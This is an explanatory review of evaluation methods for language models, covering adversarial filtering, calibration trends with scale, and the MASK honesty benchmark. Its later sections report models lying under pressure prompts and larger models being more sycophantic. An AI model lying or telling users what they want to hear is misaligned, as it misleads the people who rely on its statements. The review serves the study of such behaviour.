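In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models to see how much the choice of filter model matters. Two of the datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two test common sense. The filter trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each question, removes the questions that most classifiers get right, and repeats until few easy ones remain.

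Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed from one filter to another. On the two sentence datasets, the strongest filters left all the scores within a range of about ten points, so a few answers could move a model several places in the ranking.

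A model generally fell several places in the ranking when it was the filter, and none rose. On three of the datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the filter became stronger. Both effects flatten or reverse a trend with capability when the filter is a strong model. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that filtered it.

They also found that stronger filters kept more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these questions may be mislabelled and others ambiguous. In either case, a single answer key makes a confident model look worse than it is, much as the wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam did.

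*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, is one of the few safety benchmarks that report a check on their own filter. It kept a harmful request only if at least two of five existing models refused it. This rule is the opposite of an adversarial filter because it keeps requests that some of the filter models handled safely, so it could favour models related to them.

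Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filter families with three models from other families. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the 15 models averaged about 1.1 points higher. A test across models gave no evidence of a difference (p = 0.30), but the 95% resampling interval for the difference ran from 0.03 to 2.11, just excluding zero. With only three outside models, neither result is conclusive.

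The authors attribute the difference to the strong safety training of the Claude and GPT models. They point out that without those two families, the remaining families used in the filter average 5.96, below the 6.17 average of the models outside it. But Claude and GPT are the two highest-scoring families, so removing them selects on the outcome and would lower the group's average whether or not the filter had helped it. The authors also note that Claude Sonnet 4, the one model used in both the filter and the test, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1. This is also weak evidence, because Opus could be safer for other reasons. A more direct check would compare the two groups on the requests that the filter rejected.

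### Dropping results near chance

Some researchers apply nearly the opposite rule and discard tasks on which models do little better than guessing, because the noise in many such results would obscure a real trend. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so one guessing model can easily beat another by five points through luck.

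But small models are the most likely to score near chance, so the rule removes mostly their results and restricts the range of capability. It also removes them unevenly. If researchers require 30% accuracy on those 100 questions, about 15% of guessing models will pass by luck, and the results will overstate how much these models know. (The MASK benchmark's exclusion of answers without a stable belief raises a similar problem, which a later section takes up.)

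Results from models with near-chance accuracy can also be informative about safety. A model that guesses with chance-level confidence is well calibrated, while one that guesses with 90% confidence is badly calibrated. Dropping both models hides this difference. On the tasks with U-shaped scaling, where performance falls and then recovers as models get larger, dropping the small models would leave only the recovery.

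The rule is easiest to abuse when researchers apply it after seeing the results, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) illustrates. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a single number, which researchers normally choose to fit one correct label per question. When people disagree about the label, a better target is the share of people who chose each one. Dogah measured how much fitting to single labels instead worsens a model's Brier score, and predicted that this effect would grow with model size.

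The language tests used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah tested three models, with 66 million to 340 million parameters, on the parts of ChaosNLI derived from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

| Model, smallest first | SNLI part: accuracy | SNLI part: gap | MNLI part: accuracy | MNLI part: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
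| DistilBERT | 75% | 0.045 | 50% | 0.134 |
| BERT-base | 71% | 0.050 | 53% | 0.119 |
| BERT-large | 53% | 0.053 | 52% | 0.074 |

The gap grew with model size on the SNLI part and shrank on the MNLI part. Dogah counted the SNLI result as support for the prediction but called the MNLI result inconclusive, on the grounds that accuracy of 50% to 53% was near chance. Guessing among three labels gives 33%, though. Always choosing the most common label might score higher and would be a fairer baseline. BERT-large's accuracy on the SNLI part was also only 53%, but Dogah kept that result. Excluding it by the same standard would leave only two models to support the trend.

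The discarded trend is also much clearer than the one Dogah kept. On the MNLI part, the gap fell by 0.060, while repeated runs varied by at most 0.007. On the SNLI part, it rose by only 0.008 in total, and BERT-large's result varied by 0.007 between runs. Accuracy on the SNLI part also fell as the models grew, so the small rise may have more to do with accuracy than with model size.

Dogah reported the reversal openly and tried to explain it in other ways. One possible cause was how BERT-large had been trained for the SNLI part, but the reversal remained after Dogah replaced that model. A second method of adjusting confidence gave the same order. Dogah still counted the MNLI results towards another prediction, that the gap would be larger for language than for images. Including them raises the average language gap from 0.049 to 0.079. If near-chance accuracy makes a result unreliable, that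 result should be treated as unreliable for every hypothesis.

### Questions chosen because large and small models differ

Researchers sometimes select questions on which small and large models differ widely in accuracy, to study what causes the difference. The selected questions can show a large difference even if the two groups are equally accurate overall. Suppose ten small and ten large models each independently have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. The small models will lead by at least 40 points on about 6% of questions by chance, with an average lead of 45 points on those questions. If twenty new models of the same kind answered the same questions, the expected lead would be zero.

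Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and selected 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion. The small models led by an average of 28.4 points on these 115 problems. The selection rule guarantees that small models lead on every selected problem and inflates their average lead, but Hakim treats both results as signs of a systematic effect. The significance tests are also flawed because they compare the two groups on problems chosen for the difference between them.

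Hakim then asked seven models to answer the selected problems briefly. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the small models' fell by 3. Hakim concludes that large models fail these problems because they write too much. That may be partly right, since the instruction shortened their answers by 60%. But the problems were selected for large models' failures, so we would expect some gain from regression to the mean after almost any change of prompt. The large models moved ahead on two of the five benchmarks, which Hakim presents as a reversal, but those benchmarks contributed only 13 and 11 of the selected problems. Giving the same instruction on all 1,485 problems, and also testing a different rewording that doesn't ask for brevity, would help separate the two explanations.

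Running the models several times on each question makes it less likely that questions are selected by luck. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) ran two pairs of models ten times on each question and kept the questions where the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher. If both models had a true success rate of 50%, only about 0.6% of questions would pass by luck. This left 115 questions for one pair and 106 for the other. Most of these probably reflect real differences between the models, but they are not typical, because the larger models led by an average of only 6.4 and 7.4 points across all questions.

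Lin and Huang used the selected questions to study how the models reason. They gave another model pairs of solutions, a correct one from the larger model and an incorrect one from the smaller model, and asked it to explain why the larger model had succeeded. The most common theme was better use of a problem's constraints. This may be an advantage of size, but almost any correct solution may use the constraints better than an incorrect one. Repeating the analysis on questions that only the smaller model answered correctly would show which is the case.

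Studies that select questions for showing a difference need fresh data to measure that difference. When models sample their answers randomly, new runs on the same questions remove the luck of individual answers. Hakim's models always chose the most likely next word, so rerunning them would mostly reproduce the same answers. A fair test would need new models or new problems. Researchers can also choose questions using half of the models in each size group and measure the difference with the other half. Even then, the result applies only to questions of the selected kind. The Inverse Scaling Prize favoured tasks with steep declines, so some flattening on later models was to be expected.

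## Whether calibration improves with scale

Larger language models usually answer more questions correctly, so a calibration measure that depends on accuracy will show a trend with size even if larger models are no better at judging their own answers. The share of the reported improvement that this explains depends on how researchers measure confidence and which questions they ask.

### The claim in 2022

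Early evidence was mixed. Image classifiers had become more overconfident as they grew, but *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that larger versions of T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters, were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) later suggested that the difference arises from when developers stop training. Developers of language models stop before the model's probabilities start to fit unseen text less well, while developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care mostly about accuracy.

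*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) made the best-known case that calibration improves with scale. It tested four Anthropic models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each question came with lettered options, and a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, calibration error fell as the models grew, and it fell further when the prompt included worked examples. With the options listed this way, larger models also did no worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA.

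The result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The result also applied mainly to base models. Versions trained to be helpful and harmless assistants looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers used temperature scaling to make their probabilities less extreme. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on trivia questions to predict whether they would know the answer. The predictions were well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of question.

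Kadavath and colleagues left out models below 800 million parameters because they performed poorly on many of the tests. Excluding them could affect the trend in either direction, because very small models would be well calibrated if they guessed with chance-level confidence but poorly calibrated if they guessed confidently. Results from four model sizes by one developer also can't show whether other model families follow the same pattern.

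Still, rising accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the improvement in calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG Bench tasks. If the models had been about equally confident on every task, their calibration error would have been larger on the harder ones.

### Stated confidence that hardly moves

The pattern is different when models state their confidence as a number. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, by Shen, tested eleven chat models on 1,271 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark and 617 questions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the science results for the Qwen2.5 family. The next two parts of this section explain its last two columns.

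| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Calibration error fell by 0.474 from the smallest model to the largest. As the first section noted, the median stated confidence was high for every model, so the error fell mainly because accuracy rose towards it. For a model that is overconfident at every level, average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error. By this formula, average confidence rose from about 0.83 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.94 for the largest, an increase of 11 points, while accuracy rose by 58 points. For the three Gemma 3 sizes, the formula gives average confidence of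 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, while accuracy rose from 25.5% to 89.2%.

Across all 22 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error is −0.98. Model size seems to have little effect on calibration once accuracy is the same. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B got 66.5% of the science questions right with a calibration error of 0.210, and the 7B model got 69.2% of the TruthfulQA questions right with an error of 0.211.

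The order of the answer options can change measured calibration by changing accuracy. Shen found that the correct option always came first in the version of TruthfulQA used for the study. A model that always chose the first option with 90% confidence would have scored 100%, with a calibration error of 0.10. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy would score 24.8%, with an error of 0.65. Without the shuffle, any small model that favoured the first option would have looked accurate and well calibrated.

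### Correcting the average confidence

Platt scaling converts stated confidence into more realistic probabilities, using questions with known answers. The formula is

ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

where c is the stated confidence, ĉ is the corrected confidence, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability. The number a stretches or compresses differences in confidence, and b raises or lowers all of it. Suppose a model always states 0.9 but is right only 34% of the time. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20, so setting a to 1 and b to −2.86 gives −0.66, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.34.

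Shen fitted a and b separately for each model and question set using 200 questions, then measured calibration on the rest, and the size trend disappeared. On the science questions, the smallest Qwen model had an error of 0.022, slightly lower than the largest model's 0.033. Errors of two or three points are about what we would expect when a model's accuracy is estimated from only 200 questions.

Temperature scaling, a different correction, leaves an apparent trend in the same data. The remaining errors, from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, were 0.168, 0.139, 0.014, 0.038 and 0.033. Temperature scaling can move confidence towards 0.5 but never across it. Shen proved that if a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, the error left after temperature scaling must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy. For the smallest Qwen model, that lower bound is 0.163. So the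 correction method kept the small models' errors large.

A small model can have a low calibration error after Platt scaling even if its stated confidence contains no information about which of its answers are right. In that case, Platt scaling gives every answer a probability close to the model's overall accuracy.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Platt scaling does not change AUROC as long as the slope a is positive, because the answers stay in the same order.

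On this measure, the larger Qwen models did improve modestly. AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.655 on the science questions and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. The largest model got only about 100 science questions wrong, so its science AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Even so, the rise of 0.133 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The other families give weaker support. Among the Llama models, AUROC on the science questions rose from 0.531 to 0.538. The largest Gemma model reached 0.640 on TruthfulQA. It answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC there was only 0.509, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

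Shen also looked for a confidence threshold above which a user could be 95% sure that the error rate was at most 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations had one. Two were the larger Qwen models on the science questions, where the models were already right about 90% of the time and at least 93% of answers passed the threshold. Confidence was more useful in the third, the 14B model on TruthfulQA, where 43.6% of answers passed and 14.2% of those were wrong, compared with 21.5% of all its answers.

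### How task difficulty sets the direction

If confidence stays fixed at c and accuracy is a, calibration error is |c − a|. As models improve, the error falls until accuracy reaches c, and after that the error rises. Suppose three models always state a confidence of 0.8, and each takes an easy test and a hard one.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the easy test | 80% | 88% | 96% |
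| Calibration error on the easy test | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on the hard test | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Calibration error on the hard test | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

If larger models are more accurate but equally confident, their calibration can get worse with size on an easy test and better on a hard one. When two models have the same confidence, the more accurate one has the larger calibration error if their average accuracy is above that confidence, and the smaller error if it is below. A benchmark author who drops tests that large models have nearly solved will therefore tend to find that calibration improves with scale. Adversarial filtering has the same effect, which is probably why newer models had much lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam.

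Combining tests can hide miscalibration on the individual tests. If the two tests above have equal numbers of questions, the large model's combined accuracy is 78% and its calibration error is only 0.02, because its 16-point underconfidence on one test nearly cancels its 20-point overconfidence on the other.

Models that state their confidence are usually too overconfident for the rising part of the curve to matter much. If a model's confidence were fixed at 0.95, its error could not exceed 0.05 once accuracy reached that level. Shen's results show no such rise, since the most accurate model also had the lowest error. The more realistic risk is that the choice of questions changes how steep the improvement looks.

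Question difficulty can have a very large effect on measured calibration. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (*Calibration Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them larger than Shen's, on four sets of open-ended questions. The average calibration error of stated confidence was 0.15 on SciQ, which has science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about facts of varying obscurity. The models' accuracy on the two sets differed by nearly 50 percentage points. Comparing large models on PopQA with small ones on SciQ could easily make the large models look much worse calibrated.

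### Confidence measured from repeated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence from repeated answers instead of asking the model to state it. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, and similarly at other confidence levels.

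In one study, researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. Among base models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated. Nearly all of these models were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones had little room to improve.

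This result also held on SimpleQA, whose questions were selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. That selection could have made the base models look overconfident, but they apparently became less confident on the hard questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the result to how base models learn. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability to other answers would reduce the penalty. Training should lead to this correction if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This is easy for a question about a capital city but hard for a long calculation, where the answer comes only at the end. As the theory predicts, base models that wrote out their reasoning were poorly calibrated on mathematics.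 The researchers have proved only parts of the argument, so the experiments are its main support.

Chat models were often overconfident, and among these the researchers found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what a mathematical limit imposes. An overconfident model's calibration error can be at most 1 minus its accuracy, which is the error of a model that is always certain (the fixed-confidence formula with c set to 1). This limit falls as accuracy rises, so models close to it will show a strong trend, as Shen's did, while models well below it may show none.

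Accuracy can also exceed confidence. When base models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts at each problem gave other answers, so the models were underconfident. Calibration error tended to fall again as accuracy approached 100%, though Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure whether that pattern is robust.

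### Entropy calibration

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies a kind of calibration that does not involve right and wrong answers. A model is calibrated in this sense if its entropy equals its log loss. Entropy is the model's average uncertainty about each next token while writing its own text, and log loss is its average surprise at each token of text written by people. The model's writing becomes incoherent if entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

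The researchers tested base models from four families, with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. The entropy of the models' output was too high, and the error grew as the models wrote more. The researchers fitted a power law in which the error is proportional to Nᵝ, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent β averaged about −0.05 for the articles and stories and about −0.3 for code. A tenfold increase in size would therefore cut the error by about 11% on the articles and stories and by about half on code.

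Here the strength of the trend depends on the task, even though the models and the measure are the same. A study would find that calibration improves substantially with scale if it used only programming problems, but almost no improvement if it used only Wikipedia.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words cause the difference. When a model writes a word that it has hardly seen in training, its predictions of what comes next are less certain, and its later text becomes more erratic. In their simplified theory, the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵅ. The chance of producing a word seen only once in training is then proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power 1/α − 1. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, and the chance barely falls with more data because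 more data keeps bringing in new rare words. The predictions are close to the measured values, but three datasets are too few to confirm the theory.

The exponent also depends on the model family. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, it was about zero for ordinary text and −0.2 for code. In the newer ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it was about −0.13 for ordinary text and −0.35 for code. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer training data explains this, but most developers have not published enough detail to check.

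### Mild gains within families

Xia and colleagues compared models of different sizes within families, using nine ways of estimating confidence. They mainly examined whether confidence stays the same when the wording of a prompt or answer changes, and whether it changes when the meaning of the answer does. Larger models did slightly better on these measures overall, but the trend varied between families and between ways of estimating confidence. Expected calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC also mostly improved with size, though less than in earlier studies. Xia and colleagues point out that earlier studies often considered only one or two ways of estimating confidence, so the choice of method in those studies may have produced a clearer trend.

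A narrow range of model sizes may also have weakened the result. The smallest model of known size has 7 billion parameters. In Shen's results for Qwen2.5, 96% of the fall in calibration error on science questions had already happened by that size, as had 84% of the fall on TruthfulQA.

Xia and colleagues rescaled their scores in a way that makes the size of any improvement hard to judge. Within each family, they gave the scores for each method and question set the same average and spread. This prevents differences between families from creating a trend, but it also removes the original units. If a family has only two models, their rescaled scores are the same distance apart whether calibration error fell by 0.001 or by 0.3. The 11 models come from five families, an average of only about two per family.

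Their results also show that a low calibration error can be misleading. A method based on the model's internal attention patterns had an error of 0.02 on SciQ, the lowest of the ten methods tested, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance.

### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Among chat models, accuracy had a 20.1% correlation with root-mean-square calibration error and a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score, with both measures coded so that higher meant better. Among base models, the correlations were 2.5% and 98.6%. Ren and colleagues applied both measures to the same models and questions, so the choice of models and questions cannot explain the difference between the measures.

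The explanation is that the Brier score combines two quantities. If p(c) is the share of right answers among those given with confidence c, then

Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c) × (1 − p(c))

The first term is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the answers at each confidence level are almost all right or almost all wrong. In the first section's example of five answers, the Brier score of 0.27 is the sum of 0.04 for calibration and 0.23 for refinement.

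A highly accurate model has a low refinement term in its Brier score even if its calibration is mediocre. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 100%. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. The second is overconfident by ten points but has a much better score of 0.10, made up of 0.01 for calibration and 0.09 for refinement. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend root-mean-square calibration error for comparing models.

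On very hard tasks, the Brier score can get worse as models improve. A model that is right 5% of the time and always states 5% confidence scores 0.05, while one that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% gets a worse score of 0.24. Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar when models judged whether their own programs were correct. The small models' programs were almost always wrong, so these models could get a good Brier score by always assigning a low probability of success, and the score did not improve with size. Whether calibration appears to improve with scale therefore depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as on the measure.

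The correlation of 2.5% among base models seems to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' finding, since both studies used multiple-choice questions. The conflict may arise because Ren and colleagues pooled many families, and differences between developers could hide an improvement within each family. They also compared calibration with accuracy instead of size. Nakkiran and colleagues cite two later studies that also found calibration improved with scale on multiple-choice questions, so the original claim may well hold for base models in that format.

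### Comparing the same family across measures

Several of these studies tested Qwen2.5, which helps separate the effect of the measure from the effect of model choice. In Shen's tests, the models' stated confidence became much better calibrated between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models of the same five sizes and found that semantic calibration did not generally depend on size. In Cao and colleagues' tests, entropy calibration on ordinary text improved only slowly with size, up to 72 billion parameters. A narrower range of sizes cannot explain the weaker trends, because those two studies covered at least as wide a range as Shen's.

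Besides using a different measure, Shen tested chat models, whereas the other two studies tested base models. The training that turns a base model into a chat model can damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one trained further to produce answers that people prefer. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. Ren and colleagues found that root-mean-square calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

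As with evaluation awareness, mixing base and chat models in a sample can therefore make an effect of chat training look like an effect of size. If most of the large models were chat models, the harm that chat training does to calibration could hide an improvement with size or make it look like a decline. Testing both versions of every model would avoid the problem, but developers often release only the chat version of their largest models.

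## Whether larger models are less honest

Larger models have more factual knowledge, so they can lie about more facts. To show that a model lied, a researcher must first establish what it believes, and small models often have no settled belief to contradict. If honesty appears to decline with scale, part of the reason may be this added knowledge.

### How MASK tests for lying

The best-known evidence that larger models are less honest comes from MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues that compares what a model says under pressure with its consistent answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 cases has a pressure prompt that puts the model in a realistic situation where a false statement would serve someone's purpose.

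Another language model records which version of the fact each reply asserts, and a program checks whether the statement made under pressure matches the belief. Evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief stay in the total, so the honesty score is the share of all cases in which the tested model did not lie.

The procedure seems to work reasonably well. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels led to the same verdict as the procedure 86.4% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth, its answer matched the verdict in 83.6% of cases.

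Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, honesty had a Spearman correlation of −59.9% with training compute. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's belief was true, had a correlation of +87.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that scaling improves models' knowledge but does not stop them from lying.

### Cases without a belief

A model that contradicts itself when asked neutrally cannot lie under these rules, so the case counts as honest. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. If the small model has a belief in 40% of cases and the large one in 90%, they will lie in 20% and 45% of all cases. Their honesty scores will be 80% and 55%, even though they lie at the same rate when they have a belief.

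This is a realistic concern, because Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. They therefore recalculated the scores without cases where a model had no belief. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

They also tried a stricter measure, in which they repeated each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once. The correlation with compute was weaker on this measure too, and it disappeared when they removed the cases where the model had no belief.

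An erratic model also scores worse on the ten-run measure, so that result does not show that small and large models are equally honest. A model with a 10% chance of lying on each run has a 65% chance of lying at least once in ten independent runs. Going from one run to ten raised the share of cases with a lie from 15.4% to 41.1% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but only from 49.2% to 61.9% for the largest. The smallest model's increase may have been larger simply because its behaviour was less predictable.

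### Recomputing the trend from the published results

The full results list how often each model answered honestly and how often it lied. The last column of the table shows lies as a share of honest answers and lies combined, leaving out evasive replies and cases without a belief.

| Qwen2.5 model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49.2% |
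| 1.5 billion | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57.4% |
| 14 billion | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64.3% |
| 32 billion | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60.5% |
| 72 billion | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68.0% |

Lies more than triple as a share of all cases, from 15.4% in the smallest model to 49.2% in the largest. Among cases that produced either an honest answer or a lie, the share of lies rises only from 49.2% to 68.0%, but these cases grow from 31.3% to 72.4% of the total. The overall lie rate is the product of these two percentages, so their contributions to its rise add up on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the growth from 31.3% to 72.4% accounts for ln(72.4 / 31.3) / ln(49.2 / 15.4) = 0.84 / 1.16, or about 72% of the rise.

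Up to 3 billion parameters, about 92% of the rise in lying comes from models giving either an honest answer or a lie in more cases. Above 3 billion, this accounts for only about 31% of the rise, and the rest comes from models lying in a larger share of those cases. The missing beliefs of very small models therefore exaggerate the decline in honesty, but they probably don't explain all of it.

The rank correlation with size does not show that the rise is much smaller in one column of lies than in the other. It is 0.96 for both columns because the seven models have the same order in each.

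Unlike this share, the measure that Ren and colleagues used in their own check keeps evasive replies in the total. Their table does not separate evasions from cases where the model had no belief, so it gives only a range for that measure. A model must have had a belief in at least the cases where it was honest or lied, and at most in all of them. The smallest model therefore lied in 15.4% to 49.2% of the cases where it had a belief, and the largest in 49.2% to 68.0%. So the largest Qwen2.5 model lied at least as often as the smallest on this measure too.

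Other families show a weaker or less regular trend. In Llama 2, lies make up 43.9% of honest answers and lies combined at 7 billion parameters, 46.3% at 13 billion and 48.5% at 70 billion. Across the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, the share rises from 48.5% at 1 billion parameters to 61.6% at 70 billion, then falls to 56.5% at 405 billion. The 405B model also committed to an answer far less often than the 70B model (49.6% against 70.6%). The two were almost equally accurate, so the larger one was probably more evasive rather than less knowledgeable. In Qwen1.5, the share also rises and then falls, from 56.4% at 7 billion parameters to 66.4% at 72 billion and then 56.1% at 110 billion.

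Differences between developers are larger than any of these. The share is 35.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81.6% for Grok 2.

### Why removing those cases does not settle the matter

Once a researcher drops the cases where a model has no belief, each model is scored on a different set of questions. A small model probably answers consistently only about better-known facts, while a large model's set also includes obscure ones.

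Suppose 40 of 100 cases concern famous facts and 60 concern obscure ones. When models have a belief about a fact, they lie in 30% of the famous cases and 60% of the obscure ones. Cases where a model has no belief are excluded. A small model with beliefs only about the famous facts lies in 30% of its remaining cases, while a large model with beliefs about all the facts lies in 12 + 36 = 48% of them. Lying seems to increase with scale, although neither model is more willing to lie about a given fact. If models lied more readily about famous facts, the same exclusion would hide a real increase.

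Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to lie about the extra facts they have learned. If so, part of the remaining trend comes from a change in the questions. They also found that, averaged across models, no one type of pressure prompt produced a disproportionate number of lies. Question type is therefore less likely to have a large effect, but the obscurity of the facts could still have one.

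A further problem is that a model can give in to a pressure prompt without lying if it already believes the false statement the prompt pushes it towards. If a client wants a press statement that puts the US poverty rate below 5%, a model that believes the rate was 4% can write it and count as honest, while a model that knows the true figure cannot. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had an accuracy of 20.8%, compared with 66.0% for the largest, so mistaken beliefs probably helped it count as honest more often.

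A fair comparison would measure how often each model answers honestly, lies or evades in the same cases, those in which every model consistently states the true fact when asked neutrally. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen2.5 model would limit this set to about 310 of the 1,500 cases, which would still be enough to detect a difference of 19 points, the size of the rise in the table. Leaving out the two smallest models would raise the limit to about 700, but would exclude the sizes where missing beliefs matter most.

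One of MASK's six types of case already comes close to this design. The prompt itself supplies the relevant facts, so every model has the same information and there is no need to ask what it believes. Measuring how honesty changes with scale in those cases alone would avoid most of the problem, though very small models might still misread the prompt. Ren and colleagues do not report that trend.

They did exclude whole models from a different analysis, which tested whether models that value honesty more also lie less. To measure how much a model values honesty, they asked it to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and fitted a utility function to its choices. They excluded models whose choices this function predicted less than 80% of the time. Among the remaining models, those that valued honesty more lied less. If larger models have more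 consistent preferences, as they have more consistent beliefs, this rule would remove mainly small models. The finding may then not apply to small models. The exclusion did not affect the correlation of −59.9%.

### MASK results from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the 27-model comparison on newer models, but Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that a ranking can still change depending on how the score treats cases where the model has no identifiable belief. The report gives two MASK scores for each of four open models. The ordinary score counts these cases as honest, and the normalised score leaves them out.

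| Model | Honesty | Normalised honesty |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5% | 49.8% |
| CWM, final response only | 52.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.0% | 48.4% |

CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, scores slightly above the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder on the ordinary measure and below it on the normalised one. Together, the two scores imply that CWM had an identifiable belief in about 86% of cases and Qwen3-Coder in 93%. The reversal is within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for each score. The difference in how often the two models had an identifiable belief is also much smaller than the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models must have been, so the problem should matter less when researchers compare only recent, capable models.

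The results also show that size may matter little compared with training. The most honest of the four models, gpt-oss-120b, has a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-Coder. Meta raised CWM's normalised score from 44.8% to 56.8% by instructing it to state what it knew and discuss any conflict with its instructions before answering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activations as it wrote significantly raised MASK scores.

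The negative correlation may not hold for recent large models if their developers have trained them harder for honesty. *Smarter models lie less*, the forum post discussed earlier, found weak to moderate positive correlations between MASK honesty and three capability benchmarks. This does not contradict the negative correlation, because the post used a different set of models and measured capability instead of compute.

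### Sycophancy and scale

*Safetywashing* found that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Among chat models, resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −66.8% with both capability and training compute. Among base models, the correlation with capability was −65.6%, so chat training alone does not explain the trend.

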